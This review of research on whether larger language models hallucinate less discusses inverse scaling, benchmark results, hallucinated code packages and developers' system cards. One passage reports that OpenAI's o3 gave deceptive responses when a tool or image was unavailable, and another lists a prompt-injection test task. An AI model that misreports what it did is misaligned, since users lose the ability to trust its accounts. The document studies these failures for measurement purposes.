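Recent scores on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret. In *TriEval* (2026), which used 30 of the benchmark's questions, Llama 3 8B answered 12 correctly, Mistral 7B 19 and another open model 25. Claude Haiku got none right because it wrote out explanations and the scoring program accepted only a single letter. The models still most often failed on questions about widespread cultural myths. Thirty questions are too few to rank models reliably, and the benchmark has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen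 the answers in training.

### A contest for tasks that get worse with size

TruthfulQA raised the question of how common such reversals are. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find more of them, with a top award of $100,000. Entrants submitted sets of at least 300 test items and evidence that larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on them. The organisers then ran the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also hired people to answer a sample of the items, and these people gave the intended answer at least 98% of the time.

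Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize and none met the standard for a first or second prize. McKenzie and colleagues use "larger" to mean trained with more compute, whether from more parameters or more text. Most of the models were base models without post-training.

They proposed four causes. The first column of the table lists the winning tasks, and the last column shows the results when Google later tried the same tasks on PaLM, a much larger model.

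| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | Trend with PaLM included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | Memorised text overrides the prompt | Down, then up |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation in an unfamiliar way | Memorised text overrides the prompt | Down, then up |
| Redefine | Use a symbol with a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Memorised text overrides the prompt | Down |
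| Prompt Injection | Obey an instruction to ignore later instructions | Memorised text overrides the prompt | Down |
| Modus Tollens | Infer that P is false from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Imitation of bad patterns in the text | Down, then up |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | An easier task distracts from the real one | Down |
| NeQA | Answer a question after someone has added "not" | An easier task distracts from the real one | Down, then up |
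| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | An easier task distracts from the real one | Down, then up |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help to answer a question | An easier task distracts from the real one | Down |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by its outcome | Correct but misleading examples | Down, then up |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after examples that mostly share its answer | Correct but misleading examples | Up |

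The Hindsight Neglect task shows how correct examples can mislead a model. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50. On average he would lose $35, so the bet is bad even if he wins. Before asking about a case like this, the prompt gives several worked examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in all of these examples the good bets won and the bad bets lost. A model that is good at picking up patterns can learn from them to look only at the outcome, and then it gets the final question wrong.

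The tasks in which memorised text overrides the prompt are the most relevant to false statements. In one item of the Resisting Correction task, the model must copy a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", and in the paper's example GPT-4 changed it to "priors". That error is harmless in itself, but McKenzie and colleagues worry that models could hold on to outdated or mistaken information after a user or a search engine has supplied something better.

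In another experiment, described in Communications of the ACM, Michaelov and Bergen found a similar problem with the word "few". Larger models were worse at predicting a sensible ending for sentences that contained it. Michaelov thought that as models grow, they learn a stronger association between words like "squirrels" and "nuts". That association is usually useful, but it misleads the models when a sentence is about something that few squirrels do.

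The contest proved that inverse scaling exists, but it could not measure how common it is, because entrants were rewarded for finding tasks that showed it. Even so, most submissions failed, and none of the winning tasks was a general test of factual knowledge. Selection is also a problem for *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which found 115 problems on which larger open models did worse, between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. Some problems in any large set will favour the smaller models, and picking those out afterwards makes the effect look big.

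### Trends that turn back up

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google ran four sizes of PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, on the contest's eleven winning tasks. The largest PaLM had taken about four and a half times as much compute to train as the largest model in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra.

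Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation but did not test it. Suppose the task is to round 0.03456 to two significant figures, and the options are 0.035 and 0.03. A small model can't round numbers, so it guesses and is right half the time. A medium-sized model has learned to round to decimal places, the more common task, so it picks 0.03 and scores worse than chance. A large model follows the instruction to use significant figures and picks 0.035. Tests that stopped at medium-sized models would therefore seem to show a steady decline in accuracy as size increases.

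Scores that rose with model size were sometimes still poor. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM still scored close to the smallest one or worse. On NeQA the best model was near chance, and on Pattern Match Suppression it was far below chance. McKenzie and colleagues also found that performance on Prompt Injection improved with size at first and then declined.

Changing the prompt helped more reliably than adding parameters. When Wei and colleagues put a single worked example before each question, performance on the four tasks that had still declined with size became flat or turned upward at the largest size. They then wrote out the reasoning in the example so that the model would write a chain of thought too. This made PaLM almost perfect on Modus Tollens at every size, and performance on NeQA, Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression rose steadily with size.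 The 1-billion-parameter model often gained little, probably because it was too small to reason in steps. Ordinary users don't write worked examples, as the team points out, but reasoning models now write a chain of thought without an example.

However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduced tasks on which models do worse as they use more computation to reason about their answers. This kind of scaling differs from adding parameters, but in both cases a trend may not continue beyond the range where it has been measured.

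### Larger models that answer almost everything

The best-known study on the critics' side is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, published in *Nature* in September 2024. Two years earlier, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said that the gap between what people expect models to get right and what models actually get right might shrink over time. The team, from Valencia and Cambridge, tested whether the gap had shrunk.

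The researchers tested three model families: OpenAI's GPT models, from the early GPT-3 ada to GPT-4; Meta's LLaMA; and BLOOM, the open family that Kandpal and colleagues had used to study rare facts. They gave each model thousands of questions of five types: addition, anagrams, places, science, and transforming information, such as putting a list in alphabetical order. They ranked the questions by how difficult people find them and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Desmarais (2024), in *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer...*, describes avoidant answers as those in which a model said that it could not find the answer or needed more information.

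Larger models were more accurate, according to SiliconANGLE's news report *Study* (2024), but they also avoided fewer questions. Desmarais reports a marked drop in avoidance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, summed up the result as "more correct, but also more incorrect". Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that wrong answers made up a growing share of the cases in which the models either erred or avoided the question.

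That share has the same denominator as the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience*, and it can rise sharply while a model becomes more useful. In an invented example with 100 questions, an old model gets 30 right and 30 wrong and avoids 40, while a new model gets 60 right and 35 wrong and avoids 5. Wrong answers rise from 43% to 88% of the questions not answered correctly, but fall from 50% to 37% of the answers given. Someone who reads an answer from the new model is less likely to be misled, but the new model makes five more false statements over the 100 questions.

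The researchers' case that reliability fell rests on where the errors occur as well as how many there are. People can work around a model's errors if they know where to expect them, for instance by using it for easy questions and checking its answers to hard ones. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release on the study, says that this strategy fails because the models made mistakes even on the simplest questions. Newer models had improved mostly on hard questions, so users still had to check answers at every level of difficulty. Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording, and a wording that worked well on hard questions could produce wrong answers on easy ones.

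People avoid harder questions more often than easier ones, but the models did not. This makes the fall in avoidance somewhat less worrying, because a model that declines questions regardless of their difficulty gives users little warning. Similarly, the smallest GPT-3 scored as more truthful than larger versions on TruthfulQA partly because it failed to address the question.

Volunteers in the study also judged whether the models' answers were right. Engadget reports that they typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers. SiliconANGLE gives the lower figure for easy questions and the higher one for hard questions. AlphaGalileo adds that people could tell when a question was hard but still often accepted wrong answers to it, even when they could have chosen "I'm not sure". At these rates, a reader would accept between 4 and 14 of the 35 wrong answers in the invented example.

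These figures are strong evidence that human checking is an unreliable safeguard. They are weaker evidence that larger models make more convincing errors, because showing that requires separate rates for how often people missed the errors of small and large models. The volunteers were also not experts in the subjects, as Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of comments from outside researchers.

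### Size, post-training and the age of the models

The title of the *Nature* paper names two changes, "larger" and "more instructable", and in the GPT family they mostly came together. Between GPT-3 ada and GPT-4, OpenAI added parameters, training text and a lot of post-training. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had post-training, so the drop in avoidance between them did not come simply from turning a base model into a chatbot. But OpenAI has never said how large GPT-4 is or how its post-training differed. Grading that rewards guesses could explain the drop even if size had no effect, and the published comparison can't separate the two explanations.

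Two of the other experts in the collection thought the choice of tasks and models limited the results. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also of the Open University of Catalonia, considered anagrams, additions and geographical questions particularly difficult for language models and doubted that many people use chatbots for them. Anagrams are probably hard for the same reason as counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". His objection weakens the finding about easy questions, because a task that is easy for a person may be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to its general reliability. But users still have no way of knowing which simple tasks are hard for a model.

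Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and taken more than a year to publish it. He thought the results probably held for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which developers had built in much the same way as their predecessors. He was less sure about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released two weeks before the paper. When he tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, it did much better on problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Curto also regretted the absence of newer models, but acknowledged that researchers can hardly avoid fixing the list of models at some point in a study like this.

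Zhou and colleagues responded with notes on o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and found the same kinds of failure in all four. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

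The notes contain dozens of examples but no error rates, and the researchers call them anecdotal. The examples of failure to decline come from the hardest 1% of questions in each domain, where a model that always answers is bound to look bad. Haya Coll's informal test has the same weakness but skews the other way. The two are compatible because o1 could make far fewer of these errors than GPT-4 and still make some on easy anagrams.

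The fall in avoidance turned out to be reversible, since GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini did. SimpleQA is a different test from the one in *Nature*, but the result is strong evidence against the idea that newer models inevitably answer everything.

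## Do larger models make fewer factual errors today?

In most current model families, the larger models make fewer factual errors than the smaller ones, mainly because they store more facts. They are not reliably better at indicating when they lack an answer, and on some kinds of questions, extra size has hardly reduced errors.

A model's error rate also depends heavily on the test. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate can be as low as about 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. On the paper's own benchmark, GPT-5's rate was 72%. Models are therefore best compared on the same test.

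### Checking claims against their citations

Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, a mechanic said he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them obscure and half with more than 1,000 citations. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model generates a follow-up question from the conversation so far, so every conversation has three turns.

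Each prompt tells the model to cite sources for its factual claims. For law, research and medicine, the checking software picks out cited claims, finds each source on the web and reads its text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

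Coding answers rarely cite anything, so a judge model reads the whole response and looks for instructions to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. One invented function fails the response. The figures below are therefore percentages of checkable claims for the first three subjects and of responses for coding, and the average combines the two.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
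|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 87% | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
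| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

In both families, the average falls at every step up in size. The gains are large in law and coding but small in research and medicine. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini on medical questions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so the evidence that these models differ in size comes from how the companies name and sell them. The models also differ in other ways. For instance, the training data for the two smaller GPT-5 models ends four months earlier than GPT-5's.

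The 93% failure rate in medicine can include true statements, because a statement fails if the cited guideline supports only part of it or if the model attached it to the wrong document. Most failures were of this kind. On research questions, 39% of Opus 4.5's citations failed the check on the source itself, while 84% failed the check on what the source says. The checking software can also be wrong. On about 120 research claims that two people labelled by hand, it agreed with them 97% of the time about whether the source was real and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The same strict rules applied to every model, so these problems affect the models' scores more than their ranking.

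### What web search and later turns change

Web search lowered Opus 4.5's average by 30 points, while moving from Haiku to Opus lowered the average by about 20. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse in law and Opus did slightly worse in coding.

Search works best against invented sources. On research questions, it cut failures of the source check from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 39% to 7% for Opus. Failures of the content check fell proportionally less, from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 84% to 30% for Opus. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess at its details.

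In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier mistakes, which stay in the input because each new answer takes in the whole conversation. On research questions, GPT-5 gave 299 incorrect references in the first turn and repeated 16 of them later, while the newer GPT-5.2 gave 166 and repeated 34. Most incorrect references were never repeated, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. In coding, the rate fell over the three turns, probably because the conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

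### Knowing more without guessing less

Fan's test requires a long answer, which gives a model little chance to decline. *AA-Omniscience* tests single facts and lets the model abstain. One question asks for the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law. Another asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer "24.8" counts as right, "25" as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

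Among the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested in November 2025, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, did not consistently fall. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2 with a trillion, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. These models come from different companies, so differences in training could explain the result. But Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study that similarly found that larger models generally hallucinated less on questions they should answer, but not necessarily on those they should refuse.

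Among the Claude 4.5 models, Haiku, the smallest, had a higher hallucination rate than Sonnet in Fan's test (80% against 66%) but a lower one on *AA-Omniscience* (26% against 48%). Haiku had less factual knowledge but declined to answer more often when it had the option.

A larger model can make fewer errors than a small one even if their hallucination rates are the same. Suppose that a small model gets 20 of 100 questions right and a larger one gets 40 right, and that both answer 80% of the rest wrongly and decline the others. The small model gives 64 wrong answers and the larger one 48, even though the larger one is no better at declining questions it can't answer correctly.

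### Standings from November 2025 to November 2026

The launch results show the same separation among leading models. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model, November 2025 | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
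| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about a quarter more wrong answers. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, at 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two days after the benchmark, took the lead with 13 points. *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from The Decoder, reports that its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's. That implies about 53% of its answers were right and 40% were wrong, so it led because it answered more questions correctly. On the questions it didn't get right, it still gave a wrong answer roughly 85% of the time instead of declining to answer. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash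 is smart*. In later *AA-Omniscience* standings on the same questions, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Very small models can have even lower hallucination rates. At one point Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, at 1%. This means the model declined or gave a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it didn't get right. It rarely gives wrong answers, but it is of little use as a source of facts.

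In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark. This lowered most models' scores, so results on the new version, v1.1, can't be compared with older ones to measure progress. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led v1.1 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable was the most accurate, with 68% of its answers right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, ahead of Carbon at 11%.

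Fable, the most accurate model, got 22% of all questions wrong, which is about 69% of those it didn't get right. Carbon got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, and left the remaining 37% or so unanswered or partly answered. Argon must have got fewer than half of the questions right, since it isn't in the top three on net score. Fable still guesses on most of what it doesn't know, while the two Gemini models mostly abstain. Because the models' sizes aren't known, the standings can't show how much of this difference is due to parameter count.

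*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes the lowest rate to Carbon instead, citing data from 7 November. Voss may have confused the two Gemini models, since 4.2% rounds to Argon's figure. Voss may also have used a different denominator, since Carbon's wrong answers came to nearly 5% of all questions. Unless the standings changed within that week, the 11% that Artificial Analysis published is the figure to use for Carbon.

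### Impossible requests and invented packages

Programming is a sharper test of whether larger models recognise what they can't do. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 open-weight models with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters. They gave the models 270 requests that no program could satisfy or that contained a trap, such as a misspelled name. They also included 91 similar requests that had a solution, to catch any model that refused everything.

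Some requests were impossible in theory, such as finding the exact number of distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory, however many items there were. Others named plausible things that don't exist, such as dotenv-vault-lite. This was supposed to be a package, a ready-made piece of code that programmers can download, but nobody had published one with that name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The right response is to say that the package doesn't exist, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, usage examples, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models made up code for the same request.

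A language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels in 94% of a sample of 138. The table shows how often models of each size produced code or claims with no basis in reality.

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

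The packages in the last column are a subset of the invented names in the column before it. Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, but their improvement on invented names was much smaller, and the correlation with parameter count there was too weak to rule out chance. Even this may overstate the largest group's improvement, because much of it came from one model, MiniMax-M3, which had a rate of 31% on invented names. The other four large models average about 69%, barely better than the middle group, and about 94% on JavaScript and Rust packages, slightly worse than the middle group.

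MiniMax-M3 shows that a model can resist invented names, but in doing so it left 28 of the 361 requests unanswered because it used its full limit of 16,384 tokens on reasoning. Eight of those 28 requests had a solution.

The cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller about 21 billion, and both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger did slightly better on theory (26% against 30%) but no better on plausible inventions (80% against 79%). The size groups are less reliable evidence because Dasu and colleagues ran models up to 32 billion parameters with their weights rounded to 4 bits, and larger ones at full precision. Rounding can make a model worse, so it may account for part of the apparent benefit of size.

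The contrast makes sense given how models learn facts. Textbooks and forum posts repeatedly explain that certain problems have no solution, and a larger model learns more of their content. Hardly any text says that the invented package dotenv-vault-lite does not exist. To detect that it is fake, a model would need to have learned the real packages well enough to treat an unfamiliar name as suspect. Misspelled names are much easier to detect because they resemble the real ones, and models avoided that trap 86% of the time.

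A side experiment by Fan and colleagues seems to contradict this. Across 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often when a painting or research paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that an obscure item appears in the training text just enough to encourage a guess. The two studies used different models, but the form of the request may matter more. Fan's team asked for facts, such as who wrote a paper, while a programmer assumes the package exists and asks the model to do a task. Coding requests phrased as a job for internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for those phrased as coming from someone learning the language. Each request was phrased only one way, so differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

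Besides wasting time, these failures create a security risk. Attackers can register a package name that models tend to invent, and a developer who follows the model's instructions then installs the attacker's code. About two thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that had a solution. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the registries automatically, whatever the size of the model.

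### Decline within a long answer

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that larger models are less reliable in another way: they make fewer mistakes at the start of a long answer, but their error rate climbs faster as they write. Chakrabarti generated long answers with 11 models from three families. Anthropic's Claude then split the answers into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported, using web search for most of the tests.

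He then fitted a curve to estimate how the chance of an unsupported claim changes over the course of an answer. The initial gap is the share of claims that are unsupported at the beginning, and degradation is the relative increase in that share by the end. If 10% of claims are unsupported at the beginning and 25% at the end, the initial gap is 10% and degradation is 150%.

The table gives his results for six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on LongFact++, an extended version of LongFact. The share at the end and the increase in points are calculated from his figures.

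| Parameters | Initial gap | Degradation | Unsupported at the end | Increase in points | Supported over the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 | 37.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 | 51.7% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 | 59.3% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 | 68.7% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 | 75.2% |

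The largest model had the lowest share of unsupported claims at both the beginning and the end, and its last claims were more reliable than the smallest model's first ones. Its degradation was 11 times as high as the smallest model's, but in percentage points, the share of unsupported claims rose most for the 4-billion-parameter model and less for larger ones.

Much of the trend comes from dividing by the initial gap, which shrinks as models grow. The division also limits how much degradation a weak model can show. On a test of biographies, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported. That rate could have risen by at most 11% before every claim was unsupported, and it rose by 5.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate started at 13.8% and rose by 230%. Chakrabarti's claim that degradation grows up to 39-fold appears to rest on these two models.

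His own fitted curves offer a fairer measure, the odds that a claim is unsupported, because odds have no such ceiling. On LongFact++, these odds rose about 1.5-fold over the course of an answer from the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.1-fold over one from the largest. Most of that difference was already present at 4 billion parameters. By this measure, larger models do seem to decline more, but the effect is far smaller than the headline figure.

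Errors also cluster. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, the 0.6-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time after a supported one and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 39% and 60%. The larger model made unsupported claims less often in both cases, but in its answers one error was a stronger sign that another would follow. This fits the snowballing that Muru Zhang and colleagues described in 2024 and resembles the way false references returned in Fan's conversations.

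To test whether the decline reflects more than missing knowledge, Chakrabarti used a larger model as a reference while a smaller one wrote. Where the two disagreed sharply, he made the smaller model less likely to choose the tokens on which their disagreement was unusual, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is good evidence that the choice of tokens along the way matters, but weaker evidence that the smaller models already had the knowledge, because the reference model's probabilities supplied information they may have lacked. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling on what a practical method could achieve.

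In Chakrabarti's overall figures, larger models mostly did better. Across three tests and three model families, the share of supported claims rose in 22 of the 24 steps from one model to the next larger one. Both exceptions were between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Differences between families could be as large as differences between sizes. On the biographies, 76% of the claims from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had support, compared with 65% from a Qwen3 model four times its size. Chakrabarti is the preprint's only author, and no person checked Claude's labels. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to models that check their work before answering.

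## What besides size has lowered error rates?

A new model can have both a higher share of right answers and a higher share of wrong ones than its predecessor. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In their system card, which describes the models' safety tests, OpenAI reported that both hallucinated more than its earlier reasoning model, o1, on a test called PersonQA.

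PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. The table also gives results for SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. OpenAI published the shares of right and wrong answers. These often add up to less than 100%, so they appear to be shares of all questions. The last column gives the remainder, which would be the questions the model didn't answer.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | No answer |
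|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | PersonQA | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| o1 | SimpleQA | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | SimpleQA | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. It explained o3's results by saying that the model makes more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones, but said the cause needed more research. The PersonQA results fit that explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o1 had guessed whenever it was unsure, its results might have been much the same as o3's.

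Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently published no details of PersonQA, and he wasn't sure the result deserved dozens of headlines about o3 hallucinating more. The gap between o1 and o3 was much smaller on SimpleQA, which partly supports his doubt.

### What OpenAI reports for GPT-5

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described reducing factual hallucinations as one of the aims of GPT-5's training. The company tested the new models on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. Another language model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims and checked them. The results below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-4o and gpt-5-main answer quickly, while o3 and gpt-5-thinking reason first.

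| Model | Wrong, of all claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Writing less explains little of the drop in gpt-5-thinking's errors. It made about 6% fewer correct claims per response than o3, while its wrong claims fell from roughly 1.1 to 0.3. Writing less may have helped gpt-5-main more, since its correct claims fell by 13%.

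When people judged the same claims independently, they agreed with the grading model only 75% of the time. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to be better than the people at spotting errors. Still, that much disagreement makes the exact rates doubtful. The ranking is more trustworthy because the same grader judged every model.

On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of questions right and 40% wrong, barely better than o3's 54% and 46%. OpenAI's two system cards differ by almost as much on o3 alone, giving its accuracy as 49% in the first and 54% in the second, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model in between. The small models changed much more, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and o4-mini had declined almost none. The even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano got only 11% right, but it also got fewer wrong than gpt-5-thinking,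 31% against 40%, because gpt-5-thinking declined just 5% of the questions.

OpenAI says little about how it achieved this. Its most specific account concerns requests that a model can't fulfil. The company disabled a search tool or left out an image that the user asked about, and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting the problem. In tests with the search tool disabled, o3 gave deceptive responses in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. With the image missing, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions with missing information or false premises, where o3 declined 44% of the unanswerable questions and gpt-5-thinking declined 53%. The training seems to have worked best on situations similar to those it covered.

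### Later claims from developers

In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures come from internal tests, and the announcement gives no absolute rates.

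It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted false claims per answer or as a share of all claims. If it counted them per answer, shorter answers would account for part of the drop, and the company says the new model's answers are more concise. Suppose the old model averaged 20 claims per answer, 2 of them false, and the new one averages 12, with 0.95 false. The number of false claims per answer would fall by 52.5%, but the share of claims that are false would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

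Another weakness of tests built from flagged conversations, which thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*, is that they start from cases in which an older model failed. A new model that is no better overall would fail in partly different places, so it would look better on such a test. The same weakness affects the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. Astra was also much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The gains were largest when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

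Readers also can't combine the figures from successive cards into a trend. In the original card for GPT-5's thinking model, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses had a major error. OpenAI's later figures for the same model, as given by the news site Aigazine, were 1.1% and 7.3%. One figure fell and the other rose, so something about the test had probably changed. Within the later set, the share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 1.5% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2.

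Anthropic's recent gains look more like added knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly on a test called 100Q-Hard, against 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the company's card for Mythos Preview, cited by hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Mythos Preview was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either model, so a larger model could account for this improvement. Google's most telling result comes from an outside test, *AA-Omniscience*, on which Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%.

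### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Developers' comparisons change many things at once. A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only the reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

Researchers first tried the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, with the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers written into each prompt, but it didn't work. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

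Their second method was to have the model always answer and state a confidence p between 0 and 1. Software can then hide any answer whose confidence is below the level a user wants. The researchers averaged the first rule over all possible thresholds, which gave a simple reward:

reward = 2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

If the model has a 70% chance of being right and states 0.7, its average reward is 0.49. If it states 1 (certainty) or 0.4, the average falls to 0.40. The average reward is always highest when the model states its true probability of being right, q. That highest average is q², which increases as the model knows more, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to give up on hard problems.

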